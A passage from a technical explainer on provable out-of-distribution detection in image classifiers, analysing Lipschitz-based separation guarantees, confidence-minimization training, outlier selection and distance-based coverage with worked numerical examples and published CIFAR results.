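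Whatever its Lipschitz constant, no detector can have a covered radius larger than D/2, where D is the distance between the closest pair of known input and outlier. The pixel-by-pixel average of that pair is D/2 from each, so a larger radius would require the detector's confidence there to be both above and below the threshold.

However, a common radius of nearly D/2 does not require a globally smooth network. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures (2019)* gives the example of a classifier that switches abruptly at the midpoint between two training points of different classes. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope at the midpoint is infinite, but its output is constant around each point at any distance less than half their separation. A guarantee near the training inputs therefore needs smoothness only there, but it is difficult to prove where the network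 is steep.

A detector that only receives natural photographs, and never a blend of a cat and an outlier, might safely handle inputs at distances well beyond D/2. Proving this would require an argument that uses the difference between photographs and blends, and a Lipschitz constant contains no information about that difference.

The labels also put a lower bound on K. If two known images of different classes each have confidence 0.82 in their correct class, the probability of the first image's class must fall from 0.82 at the first image to at most 0.18 at the second, a change of at least 0.64. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, so K is at least 0.64/0.212, or about 3.0, in that norm. With the ideal gap of 0.72, the common radius is therefore below 0.12, however far away the outliers are.

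Lower confidence relaxes this limit. If every known input had confidence 0.60, confidence would need to change by only 0.20 between the two images, so K could be as low as 0.94. The gap above outliers at 0.10 would shrink to 0.50, but the limit on the radius would rise to about 0.27. Training for the highest possible confidence on known inputs therefore does not always give the largest radius.

### A nearest-neighbour rule is also right on every covered input

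A much simpler detector, with no neural network, stores the known training inputs and the outliers, finds the stored input nearest to a new one, and labels the new input "known" or "unknown" to match. With the same training inputs and the same distance, this nearest-neighbour rule is correct on every test input that Proposition A.4 covers. Choi and colleagues do not draw this consequence either.

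To prove it, let z be an unknown test input within δ of an outlier o, and suppose that its nearest training input were a known input x. Then x would be no farther from z than o is, and the triangle inequality would give

d(x, o) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, o) ≤ 2δ < D

But D is the smallest distance between a known training input and an outlier, so this is impossible. The nearest training input to z must be an outlier. The same argument works for a known test input near a known training input.

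The share of test inputs that the theorem covers because they are near a training input of their own kind therefore cannot exceed the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose that rule flags 620 of 1,000 unknown test images. Then at most 62% of the 1,000 are within the covered radius, whichever network is trained on that data. The true share may be far lower, since an image's nearest training input can be an outlier and still be far outside that radius.

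This comparison takes little compute and does not need a trained network. If the nearest-neighbour rule performs poorly on held-out data, reducing K cannot make the common-radius guarantee work with that distance. The training inputs or the distance would have to change.

The network may classify many more inputs correctly than the simple rule does. This is the usual reason for training a network, but Proposition A.4 does not cover those additional inputs, and the only evidence that the network classifies them correctly is experimental. The network also labels the inputs it accepts.

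von Luxburg and Bousquet found a closely related result from the other direction. They looked for functions that fit the training labels with the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, and showed that two natural solutions make exactly the same decisions as the nearest-neighbour rule. The function g above is one of them. Other solutions with the same constant can decide differently, so smoothness alone does not turn every network into a nearest-neighbour rule.

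The comparison no longer holds with separate radii. Suppose K = 1, t = 0.5, and two training inputs lie on a line: an outlier with confidence 0.10 at position 0 and a known input with confidence 0.55 at position 0.45. The outlier's radius is 0.40, so the detector must flag an unknown input at 0.35, because its confidence is at most 0.45. The nearest-neighbour rule would accept it, because the known input is only 0.10 away. Here the training inputs' confidences add information that distance alone does not provide. The detector can still decide this case from the stored confidences, K and the distances, without running the network on the new input.

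### Known inputs that have no labels

The proof requires every known input in the uncertainty set to have a labelled copy. But Choi and colleagues elsewhere describe that set as disjoint from the labelled data, and their appendix gives a set of 5,000 known and 1,000 unknown images. Training then lowers confidence mostly on known inputs that have no labelled copy, and the proposition as stated does not apply to them.

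The loss pulls the prediction on such a fresh known input towards uniform, as the previous section showed. Only the input's resemblance to labelled inputs, expressed in the proof as distance and K, can counteract this.

In a one-dimensional example, a labelled input lies at 0, a fresh known input at 0.1 and an outlier at 1. If K = 0.8, the fresh input's confidence can be at most 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 below the labelled input's. If K = 10, the maximum drop is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the fresh input's confidence can fall to that of a uniform prediction.

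Minimising the loss for these three inputs shows that it does fall. With ten classes, λ = 0.5 and the best predictions each K allows, the confidences are as follows.

| K | Labelled known input | Fresh known input | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At K = 5 the fresh input is already below the halfway threshold of 0.55, and at K = 10 no threshold separates it from the outlier. The gap between the labelled input and the outlier is widest in these last two rows, so a check that used only labelled inputs and outliers would give an excellent result.

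K must be at least Δ/D, because the network has to separate the labelled input from the outlier. Let a be the distance from a fresh known input to its nearest labelled neighbour. The permitted drop K · a is then at least Δ · a/D. To guarantee that the fresh input stays above a halfway threshold, K · a must be below Δ/2, which requires a < D/2 even for the smoothest network that achieves the gap. If K is five times its minimum of Δ/D, the fresh input must be ten times closer to a labelled input than the nearest outlier is. Known inputs must therefore lie much closer to each other than to unknown ones, as measured by the distance for which K holds. Two photographs of cats with different backgrounds may fail this condition even though any person would group them together.

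Experiments suggest that networks often do better than this worst case. Choi and colleagues also minimised confidence on the known images that they later used for testing, and performance dropped only slightly. Smoothness may have kept the network confident on those images, though perhaps not smoothness in pixel distance, since a network can learn features that are similar for all cats. Training may also have ended before the network fitted the unlabelled known images, the effect that Țifrea and colleagues exploit. They prove that their method works for a simple data distribution, but for image data the support is experimental.

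### Is the smoothness assumption mild?

Choi and colleagues call their smoothness assumption "mild", which is accurate for the proposition as they state it. Standard image networks consist of operations whose outputs change at a bounded rate over the range of possible pixel values, so each trained network has some finite K. The assumption could be even weaker, because continuity alone yields some δ.

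The description fits much less well once someone wants to use the result. Suppose the aim is to cover test inputs up to distance h from the training inputs. Then K must satisfy

Δ/D ≤ K < Δ/(2h)

With a gap of 0.6, a smallest distance of 0.5 between the groups and h = 0.15, K must lie between 1.2 and 2. If h is 0.25 or more, no value of K works. The condition is demanding for the network and the data together, and a finite K alone is no reason to expect either part to hold.

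Training may not find a suitable function even if one exists. Yang and colleagues showed that smooth and accurate classifiers exist in principle for data as well separated as the standard image datasets. But in their experiments, the training methods that produced the smoothest networks still left large gaps between training and test accuracy. They attribute these gaps to the training methods, so better methods might narrow them, but current methods don't guarantee that a network will be both smooth and accurate.

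Statistical theory gives a reason to doubt that smoothness alone can extend the separation to unseen inputs. Von Luxburg and Bousquet bound the error of Lipschitz classifiers on new data. For inputs spread through a cube of d dimensions, with d at least 3, the part of the bound that measures the flexibility of these functions shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training examples. Halving it takes 2^d times as many examples, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. A small colour image has 3,072 dimensions, although real photographs surely occupy a much smaller part of that space. Because of this slow rate, von Luxburg and Bousquet advise searching a restricted set of functions instead of all smooth ones.

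Judging whether the condition is "mild" requires a proved K for the trained network and the distance from typical test inputs to the nearest training input of the same kind. If K times that distance is below half the gap, the proposition covers those inputs. The designer can influence that distance before training by choosing the inputs on which the network learns to be uncertain.

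## Choosing the inputs on which to train uncertainty

The separation theorem covers an unseen unknown input only if it lies close to a training outlier, so its coverage depends on where the outliers come from. Designers have four main sources of outliers.

| Source | What has to hold | Who knows which members are unknown inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| A large general collection | Some of it resembles whatever unknown inputs arrive later | Whoever checks the collection |
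| Unlabelled data from deployment | Future unknown inputs resemble those that have already arrived | Nobody |
| Validation examples that the classifier got wrong | Future errors resemble past ones | All of them belong to known classes |
| Synthetic outliers | The generator makes images like future unknown inputs | Nobody, unless someone inspects the images |

Outlier Exposure trains uncertainty on a general collection of inputs, which for the CIFAR photographs was 80 Million Tiny Images. The makers of that dataset have since withdrawn it because some of its categories were derogatory terms. A designer can use a general collection without knowing where the classifier will be used, but it has to be broad enough to include images like the unknown inputs that appear there. Choi and colleagues instead use a few thousand unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used. A hospital,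 for example, may have many unlabelled scans, some of which may show diseases that are not among the classifier's classes.

### Training on unlabelled data from deployment

The method begins with ordinary training on the labelled images. Fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, then uses one batch of labelled images and one of unlabelled images at each step. The loss is the same as in Outlier Exposure, again with a weight of 0.5, but its second term covers the whole unlabelled batch, including the known images.

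In the main experiments of their 2023 paper, Choi and colleagues trained on 40,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The uncertainty set had 5,000 images according to the main text, but 6,000 according to the appendix, which lists 5,000 known images and 1,000 unknown ones. The unknown images came from one of four collections: SVHN, which shows house numbers, and TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, which consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They fine-tuned a separate network for each collection and tested it on different images from that collection.

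Choi and colleagues treat unknown inputs as the positive group, so their FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged. On CIFAR-100, with a WRN-40-2 network, the average FPR95 over the four collections was 59.4% for Outlier Exposure and 2.6% for the new method with softmax confidence as the score. Accuracy was 75.7% for Outlier Exposure and 71.2% for the new method.

Neither comparison is quite fair. The Outlier Exposure network was trained on Tiny Images and not on the test collections, so the drop from 59.4% to 2.6% mostly measures how much it helps to have samples of the unknown inputs in advance. It was also trained on all 50,000 labelled images, while the confidence-minimization network used 40,000. An ordinary network trained on the same 40,000 images reached 73.9%, so confidence minimization itself lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points.

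These results are better than the worst case in the previous section, where confidence collapsed on known inputs that had no labelled copy. The theorem of Bitterwolf and colleagues may explain why. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled known images come from one distribution, which is reasonable if the network does not memorise which images had labels. Known images make up five sixths of the uncertainty set, so a typical one has weight 1 in the first term of the loss and 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.42, in the second. With ten classes and clear labels, the loss is then lowest when confidence is 0.74 on known images and 0.10 on outliers.

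Choi and colleagues also used both terms of the loss from the start and trained for 100 passes instead of fine-tuning for 10. AUROC stayed at 99% or higher on all four collections, although longer training might have been expected to increase memorisation and so reduce that gap. Accuracy fell by a further two to three points.

Choi and colleagues attribute their method's success to provable separation. But they report no values for the confidence gap, the covered radius δ or K, and no distances from test images to training images, so their experiments do not test whether the theorem's conditions hold.

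### When unknown inputs resemble known ones

A network could probably distinguish the four collections from CIFAR photographs by their general look, without recognising what any image shows. Choi and colleagues also ran tests in which this is harder. The table gives FPR95, with softmax confidence as the score and unknown inputs again as the positive group.

| Known classes | Unknown images | Ordinary training | Confidence minimization |
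|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Average of four collections | 72.1% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of four collections | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.4% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Half of CIFAR-10 | The other half | 78.6% | 66.0% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | The other half | 68.8% | 67.3% |

In the fifth row, the known classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, and the unknown ones are dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The uncertainty set held 2,500 known and 500 unknown images from the same distribution as the test images. Even so, catching 95% of the unknown images required flagging 66% of the known ones.

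Sampling from the right distribution puts photographs of dogs in the uncertainty set, about 100 if the classes are balanced. The theorem also requires every future photograph of a dog to be close to one of these, and to be closer in pixel distance to other dogs than to cats. Sampling from the right distribution does not ensure either condition.

The error rate limits how many test images the theorem could have covered. Suppose the theorem had covered at least 95% of the unknown images and a fraction *a* of the known ones. Some threshold would then flag all the covered unknown images and none of the covered known ones, so FPR95 could be at most 1 − *a*. FPR95 was 66%, so *a* could be at most 34%. The 2.6% in the first row implies no such limit, but a low error rate does not prove coverage either.

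In the fourth row, confidence minimization did worse than ordinary training, although its AUROC was slightly higher. Outlier Exposure reached 28.3% on the same test, so a broad collection can beat a small sample of the images that the detector will receive. However, 80 Million Tiny Images probably suits this test unusually well, because the makers of both CIFAR sets took their images from it.

### Filtering the mixture first

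Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to pick out the outliers with the gradient filter mentioned in the second section, instead of lowering confidence on every unlabelled image. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images and compute the average gradient of its loss on them.
2. For each unlabelled image, compute the gradient that would result if the predicted label were correct, and subtract the average from step 1.
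3. Find the single direction along which these differences are largest overall, measured by the sum of their squared lengths along it.
4. Score each image by the squared length of its difference along that direction. Images above a threshold become candidate outliers. The threshold can be set so that 95% of the labelled images fall below it.
5. Train a separate two-way detector to tell labelled images from candidates.

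Suppose gradients have only two components. The gradients of three known images differ from the average gradient by (0.1, 0), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and an outlier's gradient differs by (2, 1). The direction in step 3 is then about (0.89, 0.45), almost exactly the outlier's direction. The outlier scores 5.0, and no known image scores above 0.01. The filter works if outliers have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction.

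Du and colleagues prove that the limits on the filter's two error rates, described in the second section, hold with probability at least 0.9. The limits are small if the classifier can fit the known data well, there is enough data, and the average gradient of the mixture differs enough from that of the known data. The last condition is harder to meet when outliers are rare, because the known images in the mixture dilute the difference. If the classifier fits the known data perfectly, the required difference between the average gradients of outliers and known images grows as 1/√π, where π is the outliers' share of the mixture, so making outliers ten times rarer roughly triples the required difference.

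The limits also contain terms proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labelled images. WRN-40-2 has about 2.2 million parameters, and Du and colleagues used 25,000 labelled images, so √(d/n) is about 9. A share cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees little for this network unless the unstated constants are very small.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and photographs of textures as outliers, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the known images. Outliers made up a tenth of the mixture, so 1,000 unlabelled images would yield about 70 outliers and 33 known images, and nearly a third of the candidates would be known images. On CIFAR-10, the filter missed 17% of the outliers, and about a sixth of the candidates would be known images.

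Including a known image among the candidates does more harm than missing an outlier. A missed outlier leaves one fewer point around which to prove a low score, whereas successful training gives the known image a low score, and a smooth detector then flags other known images near it. Du and colleagues also prove a bound on the final detector's average error on unknown inputs from the same distribution as those in the mixture, but the bound doesn't involve distances.

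Detection still improved greatly. Du and colleagues treat known inputs as the positive group, so their FPR95 is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts as known. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, training on the unfiltered mixture with the Outlier Exposure loss, which amounts to confidence minimization, gave an average FPR95 of 18.9% over five collections. Filtering and a separate detector lowered this to 1.9%. With a cruder gradient score as the filter, the average was 23.8%, so the separate detector was not enough by itself.

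On Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the unfiltered method's FPR95 fell from 60.2% when outliers made up 10% of the mixture to 19.8% when they made up 90%. This is evidence against the advice of Choi and colleagues that filtering out known images is unnecessary once the set contains suitable outliers. Some of the improvement may come from having more outliers instead of fewer known images, since Choi and colleagues also found that detection improved as the share of outliers grew.

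Filtering reduced the error on Places365 to 3.5%, but some photographs in that dataset may belong to known classes, since CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and skyscraper. A detector that separates the two datasets this well may partly have learned to recognise which dataset an image comes from.

### Making outliers from known data

When no suitable outliers are available, a designer can generate them. It is hard to make images that lie outside the known data but close enough to it to be informative. Random noise is easy to make, but learning to flag it may not help a model flag an unfamiliar animal.

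A recent method is that of Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*. An encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of features, maps the known training images to points z₁, …, zₙ. Each possible new point z then gets an energy

E(z) = −ε log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(z, zᵢ)/ε)]

where d is a distance between points and ε sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. If all known images were at the same distance from z, the energy would equal that distance. In general it is a soft average that gives near images more weight, so it is high where known images are sparse.

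The method adds random noise to the features of the known images with the highest energy. It discards any result whose energy is too low or that is too far from the typical features of the original image's class. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the highest energy, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns those features into a picture.

Sun and Liu tested the resulting detectors on real datasets that they had not used to make the outliers. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and known inputs as the positive group, FPR95 averaged 15.3%, compared with 38.8% for Dream-OOD, an earlier method that generates images from sparse regions of the feature space. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 12.4% and 40.3%.

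Training on generated outliers sometimes worked better than training on real ones from the test collection. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and ResNet-34 as the network, Sun and Liu's generated outliers gave an AUROC of 98.7% on textures, compared with 88.5% for Choi and colleagues, whose uncertainty set included images of textures. On Places365 the figures were 89.7% and 78.6%. These are separate experiments, and the generated outliers drew on more than CIFAR-100, because Stable Diffusion had learned from an enormous number of photographs. Still, the comparison suggests that outliers near the edge of the known data can be more useful than a small, unsorted sample of the kind of images used in the test.

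Sun and Liu ran a more controlled comparison on data about machines and industrial systems, changing only how the detector's artificial anomalies were made. The average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, was 0.34 when the artificial anomalies were random and 0.43 when they were chosen by energy.

Synthetic outliers are useful for a guarantee because one can make as many as needed, run the network on each and compute its covered radius. However, the method keeps each outlier close to a known class, so an "outlier" made from a cat may simply show an unusual cat. Training then lowers the network's confidence on that cat and, because the network is smooth, on real cats that resemble it.

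### The cost on altered inputs of known classes

Li and colleagues make a related objection to outlier training in general. Many inputs that differ from the training data still belong to known classes, such as a noisy photograph of a cat or a scan from a new hospital. Users often want these labelled correctly, but a network trained to be uncertain on a wide range of inputs may lose the ability to do so. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outliers, its accuracy on such inputs was over 10% lower than with ordinary training.

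Choi and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned network only to detect unknown inputs and the original network to label the rest. Each accepted input then has to go through both networks, but the labels are as accurate as before fine-tuning. For a guarantee, only the detector would need to be smooth and have a confidence gap.

Using two networks does not entirely prevent the loss of correct labels. Suppose the original network labels 800 of 1,000 blurred photographs correctly, and the detector flags 300 of the 1,000 as unknown. At most 700 photographs can then get a correct label, however good the original network is. The detector also turns wrong labels into refusals, which may make the exchange worthwhile in a hospital with a doctor on call but not in a system that nobody supervises.

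The size of the drawback also depends on the inputs chosen. The second algorithm of Choi and colleagues uses the classifier's own mistakes. It trains a classifier normally, then splits a labelled validation set into examples the classifier gets right and examples it gets wrong. Fine-tuning then applies the usual cross-entropy to the training data and the correctly classified examples, and the uncertainty term to the misclassified ones. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier was about 95% accurate and the validation set had 5,000 images, so the uncertainty term had only about 260 images to train on.

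This algorithm raised accuracy on altered inputs. Choi and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Accuracy was 63.1% with ordinary training, 72.8% after further training on the validation images with their correct labels, and 78.7% with the uncertainty term. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the corresponding accuracies were 56.4%, 57.6% and 59.4%. The extra data therefore explains only part of the gain.

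The advantage disappeared when the test data resembled the training data. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, further training with correct labels reached 96.2%, and the version with the uncertainty term reached 94.7%. On satellite images from later years than the training data, the two performed almost equally well.

Lowering confidence does not always harm accuracy on altered inputs. Li and colleagues found harm from training on a broad set of outliers, but training on a small set of the classifier's own errors improved accuracy in two of these tests. Those errors cannot replace outliers, because they all belong to known classes. Training on them makes the classifier unsure where it has already failed, and a new disease may look nothing like the inputs it misclassified.

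### Outliers unlike those in training

Li and colleagues doubt that learned uncertainty extends far beyond the outliers used in training, because the features that separate known images from one set of outliers may be useless for another. In one test, they chose the 32 feature directions that best separated ImageNet photographs from one collection of unknown images. Using only those directions improved detection on that collection but made it worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

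Another of their experiments added a class for unknown inputs to a network with two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and trained the extra class on cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. This shows how the approach can fail, but training used only two kinds of outlier, so the result is weak evidence of how often the approach would fail with a broad collection.

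Du and colleagues obtained more encouraging results with a broad collection. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with outliers from a set of 300,000 varied images and tested the detector on collections it had not seen. The table compares this detector with detectors whose mixture contained images from the test collection itself. It gives the share of unknown images each detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

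| Test collection | Outliers from the same collection | Outliers from the varied set |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| Textures | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Scenes | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Errors rose sharply on all three collections, but the detector still caught at least 85% of the unknown images in each. It also accepted 10.2% of new images from the varied set itself, about twice the rate for house numbers. An unfamiliar kind of outlier can therefore be easier to detect than a familiar one if it looks less like the known classes.

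Sun and Liu's 2026 results support the same conclusion, since they trained their detectors only on generated outliers. But these results also vary with the collection of test images. On CIFAR-100, the detector accepted 5.4% of house-number images and 47.5% of scene images.

Learned uncertainty thus often carries over to new kinds of outlier, but nobody can yet predict which ones. All these tests group images by collection or by class, but the guarantee depends on each image's distance to its nearest training outliers. A detector may therefore catch nearly every house number even if none is close enough to a training outlier for the guarantee to apply, and it may miss a dog even after training on a hundred other dogs as outliers.

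## Measuring whether test inputs are close enough

The distances from test inputs to the training inputs determine how many test inputs the separation theorem covers. Measuring them requires a trained network, a valid K, a threshold t, and test inputs, both known and unknown, that were not used in training or in choosing t. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the distance. It must be the one for which K holds, with pixels on the same scale.
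2. Compute each training input's covered radius from its confidence, t and K, as before.
3. Compute the distance from each held-out input to every training input, and check whether any training input's radius reaches it. With a common radius δ, only the nearest outlier and the nearest known input matter.
4. Report three shares, separately for known and unknown held-out inputs: those the detector is certain to flag, those it is certain to accept, and those without a guarantee.

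The scale in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a network begins by dividing every pixel value by 0.225, a common way to standardise images. This makes all distances 4.4 times as large, so a K of 2 for the standardised images corresponds to a K of almost 9 for the original ones.

In the earlier example, with K = 2, a gap of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.45, the common radius is just under 0.15. Five held-out inputs might give these results.

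| Held-out input | Distance to nearest outlier | Distance to nearest known training input | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.08 | 0.52 | The detector flags it |
| Unknown | 0.31 | 0.40 | Nothing |
| Unknown | 0.44 | 0.12 | The detector wrongly accepts it |
| Known | 0.50 | 0.10 | The detector accepts it |
| Known | 0.60 | 0.35 | Nothing |

Measuring only the distances to outliers would miss the guaranteed mistake. If an input falls within the radius of both an outlier and a known input, its confidence would have to be both below and above the threshold, so the claimed K must be wrong.

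The shares are estimates from a sample. If 400 of 1,000 unknown inputs are covered, the true share is probably between 37% and 43%. This range assumes that the inputs are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution. If scans of the same patient were in both the training and held-out data, the estimate would be too high for new patients.

Computing the distances doesn't take long. The 2018 paper *MNIST Dataset Classification Utilizing k-NN Classifier with Modified Sliding-window Metric* compares MNIST's 10,000 test images of handwritten digits with all 60,000 training images. That takes about half a trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

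### Distances between real images

The most useful published measurements are of distances between labelled classes, not to outliers. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart in the maximum norm. This distance is 0.110 for house numbers and 0.812 for handwritten digits.

In the test where half of the CIFAR-10 classes are unknown, every test photograph of a dog is at least 0.22 from every training photograph of a cat. Covered regions with a radius below 0.22 around the known training images therefore contain no unknown test images, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the mistakes.

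Real datasets also contain errors, which a designer should look for first. Among the 73,257 house-number training images, Yang and colleagues found one that appears twice with different labels and another that is extremely noisy. If the same image appeared in both the known inputs and the outliers, there could be no positive gap between the two sets.

Even when classes are well separated, a test image may not be close to any training image of its own class, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. They gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in the maximum norm. They call the results accuracy in their table, but the values must be error rates, since they describe the error as high in the text and the value for CIFAR-100 is 95%. Read as error rates, the results are as follows.

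| Dataset | Closest test and training images with different labels | Test images with a correct nearest neighbour | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 79% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 18% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.114 | 5% | 1% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 0.345 | 11% | 10% |

For 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the nearest training image has a different label, so every training image is at least 0.220 away. With the ideal gap, the common radius for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network is below 0.12 in this norm. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that the detector accepts these test images, even though they come from the same collection as the training data.

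Park and colleagues also note that two images of the same class can be 1.0 apart, the largest possible distance. This matters less, because a single pixel that is black in one image and white in the other is enough to put them that far apart, and the theorem requires a test input to be close to only one training input, not to the whole class.

The choice of norm affects how well the nearest training input predicts a test input's class. On the MNIST digits, *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) reports that the nearest-neighbour rule is 97.5% accurate with Euclidean distance and 79% accurate with the maximum norm. But a nearest neighbour of the right class can be far outside the covered radius. Two small colour images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel value are 5.5 apart in Euclidean distance. With the ideal gap, the common radius is 0.36/K, so one image would cover the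 other only if K were below 0.065.

### When pixel distance and meaning disagree

Two images of the same digit can be farther apart in Euclidean distance than images of different digits. For example, a 1 can be drawn as a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke two pixels to the right turns 40 pixels black and 40 white, a distance of √80, or about 8.9. Adding a bar of 2 by 8 pixels at the top of the original stroke turns it into a 7 but changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 4. In the maximum norm, both distances are 1.

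An input from an unknown class can also be close to a training input. Suppose a network was trained on the road sign for a speed limit of 30 but not the one for 80. In a small colour photograph, closing the two gaps in the 3 to make an 8 might change ten pixels by 0.5 in each colour, a distance of 2.7. Brightening the whole sign by 0.1 moves it 5.5. If the covered radius around the known sign is large enough to include the brightened version, the detector is certain to accept the unknown sign too.

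Where distances mislead in this way, making the network smoother adds guaranteed mistakes as well as guaranteed successes.

### How many outliers are needed

If future unknown inputs and the n training outliers are independent draws from the same distribution, a counting argument shows how many outliers are enough.

Divide the unit cube, which contains all possible inputs, into N cells of side δ. In the maximum norm, two inputs in the same cell are less than δ apart, so a test input is covered whenever its cell contains a training outlier. Let p be the probability that an unknown input falls in a given cell. All n outliers miss that cell with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). The cell therefore adds at most p · e^(−np) to the expected share of test inputs in empty cells. This expression is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(e·n). Adding up the cells gives

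expected uncovered share ≤ N/(e·n)

With d dimensions, N is (1/δ)^d. For δ = 0.1, the bound grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

| Dimensions | Cells | Uncovered share with 5,000 outliers | Outliers that bring the bound to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | at most 0.7% | 3,700 |
| 3 | 1,000 | at most 7.4% | 37,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | at most 74% | 370,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | no limit | 370 billion |

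For Euclidean distance the cells must be smaller still, because the diagonal of a cell is √d times its side.

Coverage is poor for evenly spread inputs, although the useless bound alone does not prove this. Each outlier covers at most a cube of side 0.2, which in ten dimensions has a volume of about one ten-millionth. Together, 5,000 outliers cover at most about 0.05% of the unit cube.

The usual reply is that real images are not evenly spread. Only cells that unknown inputs can fall into count towards N. If the only unknown inputs were photographs of one scene at different brightness and contrast, they would form a two-dimensional surface in the space of 3,072 pixel values, and a few thousand outliers might be enough.

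This reply holds for a single kind of input, but there are many kinds of unknown input. If 10,000 kinds of object each occupy 100 cells, N is a million, and bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 37 million outliers. However large n is, the outliers do not cover any kind of object that was missing from the distribution when they were collected.

*Is the k-NN classifier in high dimensions affected by the curse of dimensionality?* (2011) uses a classical result that the distance from a new input to its nearest neighbour tends to zero as the sample grows. The result holds in very general spaces, but it doesn't specify how fast the distance shrinks, so we can't use it to estimate how many outliers to collect.

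A designer can estimate how quickly the distance to the nearest outlier shrinks as outliers are added by measuring it with different numbers of outliers. If the data have d effective dimensions, the typical nearest distance shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of outliers. Suppose the median distance from held-out images to the nearest outlier is 6.0 with 500 outliers and 5.3 with 5,000. The effective number of dimensions is then log 10/log(6.0/5.3), or about 18.6, and halving the distance would take almost 400,000 times as many outliers. Collecting that many would be impractical, so the designer would need a different way to measure distance.

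Coverage can be estimated without held-out outliers by measuring the distance from each training outlier to its nearest neighbor among the others. The share of these distances above δ estimates the share of new inputs from the same distribution that would be uncovered, because each training outlier can be treated as a new input and compared with the rest.

### Bounding average confidence instead

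Even when many test inputs are uncovered, their average confidence may still have a useful bound. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, measures how far apart two collections are as a whole. Each way of pairing the members of one collection with the members of the other, splitting their weights where necessary, gives an average distance within pairs, and W₁ is the smallest such average.

Within each pair, confidence differs by at most K times the distance. Averaging over the best pairing gives

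mean confidence on test outliers ≤ mean confidence on training outliers + K · W₁

Suppose confidence on the training outliers exceeds its minimum of 1/C by 0.02 on average, K is 2 and W₁ is 0.1. The mean excess on the test outliers is then at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.22. Markov's inequality then limits the share of confident mistakes. The excess is never negative, so if a share q of the test outliers have an excess of at least 0.5, the mean is at least 0.5q, so q is at most 0.22/0.5, or 44%. Reducing this limit to 5% would require W₁ to be 0.0025.

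The bound uses the average confidence on the training outliers, so a few with high confidence weaken it only slightly. But unlike distances to the nearest training outlier, W₁ depends on the proportions of each kind of outlier. Suppose half of the training outliers are dogs and half are ships, dogs and ships are 5 apart, and all the test outliers are dogs. Each test dog may be only 0.1 from a training dog, well within the covered radius. The pairing must still match half of the test dogs with ships, which makes W₁ about 2.5 and the bound useless.

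Even two samples from the same collection can be far apart. Every pairing matches each test image with some training image, so W₁ is at least the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image. For CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, this average is at least 0.82 × 0.22, or 0.18. With K = 3.0, about the smallest value possible for a confident ten-class network, the bound allows the two samples' mean confidence to differ by 0.54.

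Someone who has the test outliers can run the network on them and average the results. The inequality is more useful for test outliers that nobody has collected yet, because it holds for every collection within a given W₁ distance of the training outliers.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) build a training method on this idea in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They train the network on whichever distribution gives the highest loss within a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions within W₁ distance ρ of the training outliers.

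The theory bounds the expected loss on real unknown inputs. With ordinary Outlier Exposure, the bound contains the term α · L · W₁, where α is the weight of the outlier loss and L is the Lipschitz constant of that loss. Training on the worst distribution in the ball reduces this term to α · L · max(W₁ − ρ, 0). For example, if W₁ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the term falls from 0.3 · α · L to 0.1 · α · L. A larger ρ reduces the term further but makes low loss harder to achieve, because the network has to do well on more distributions.

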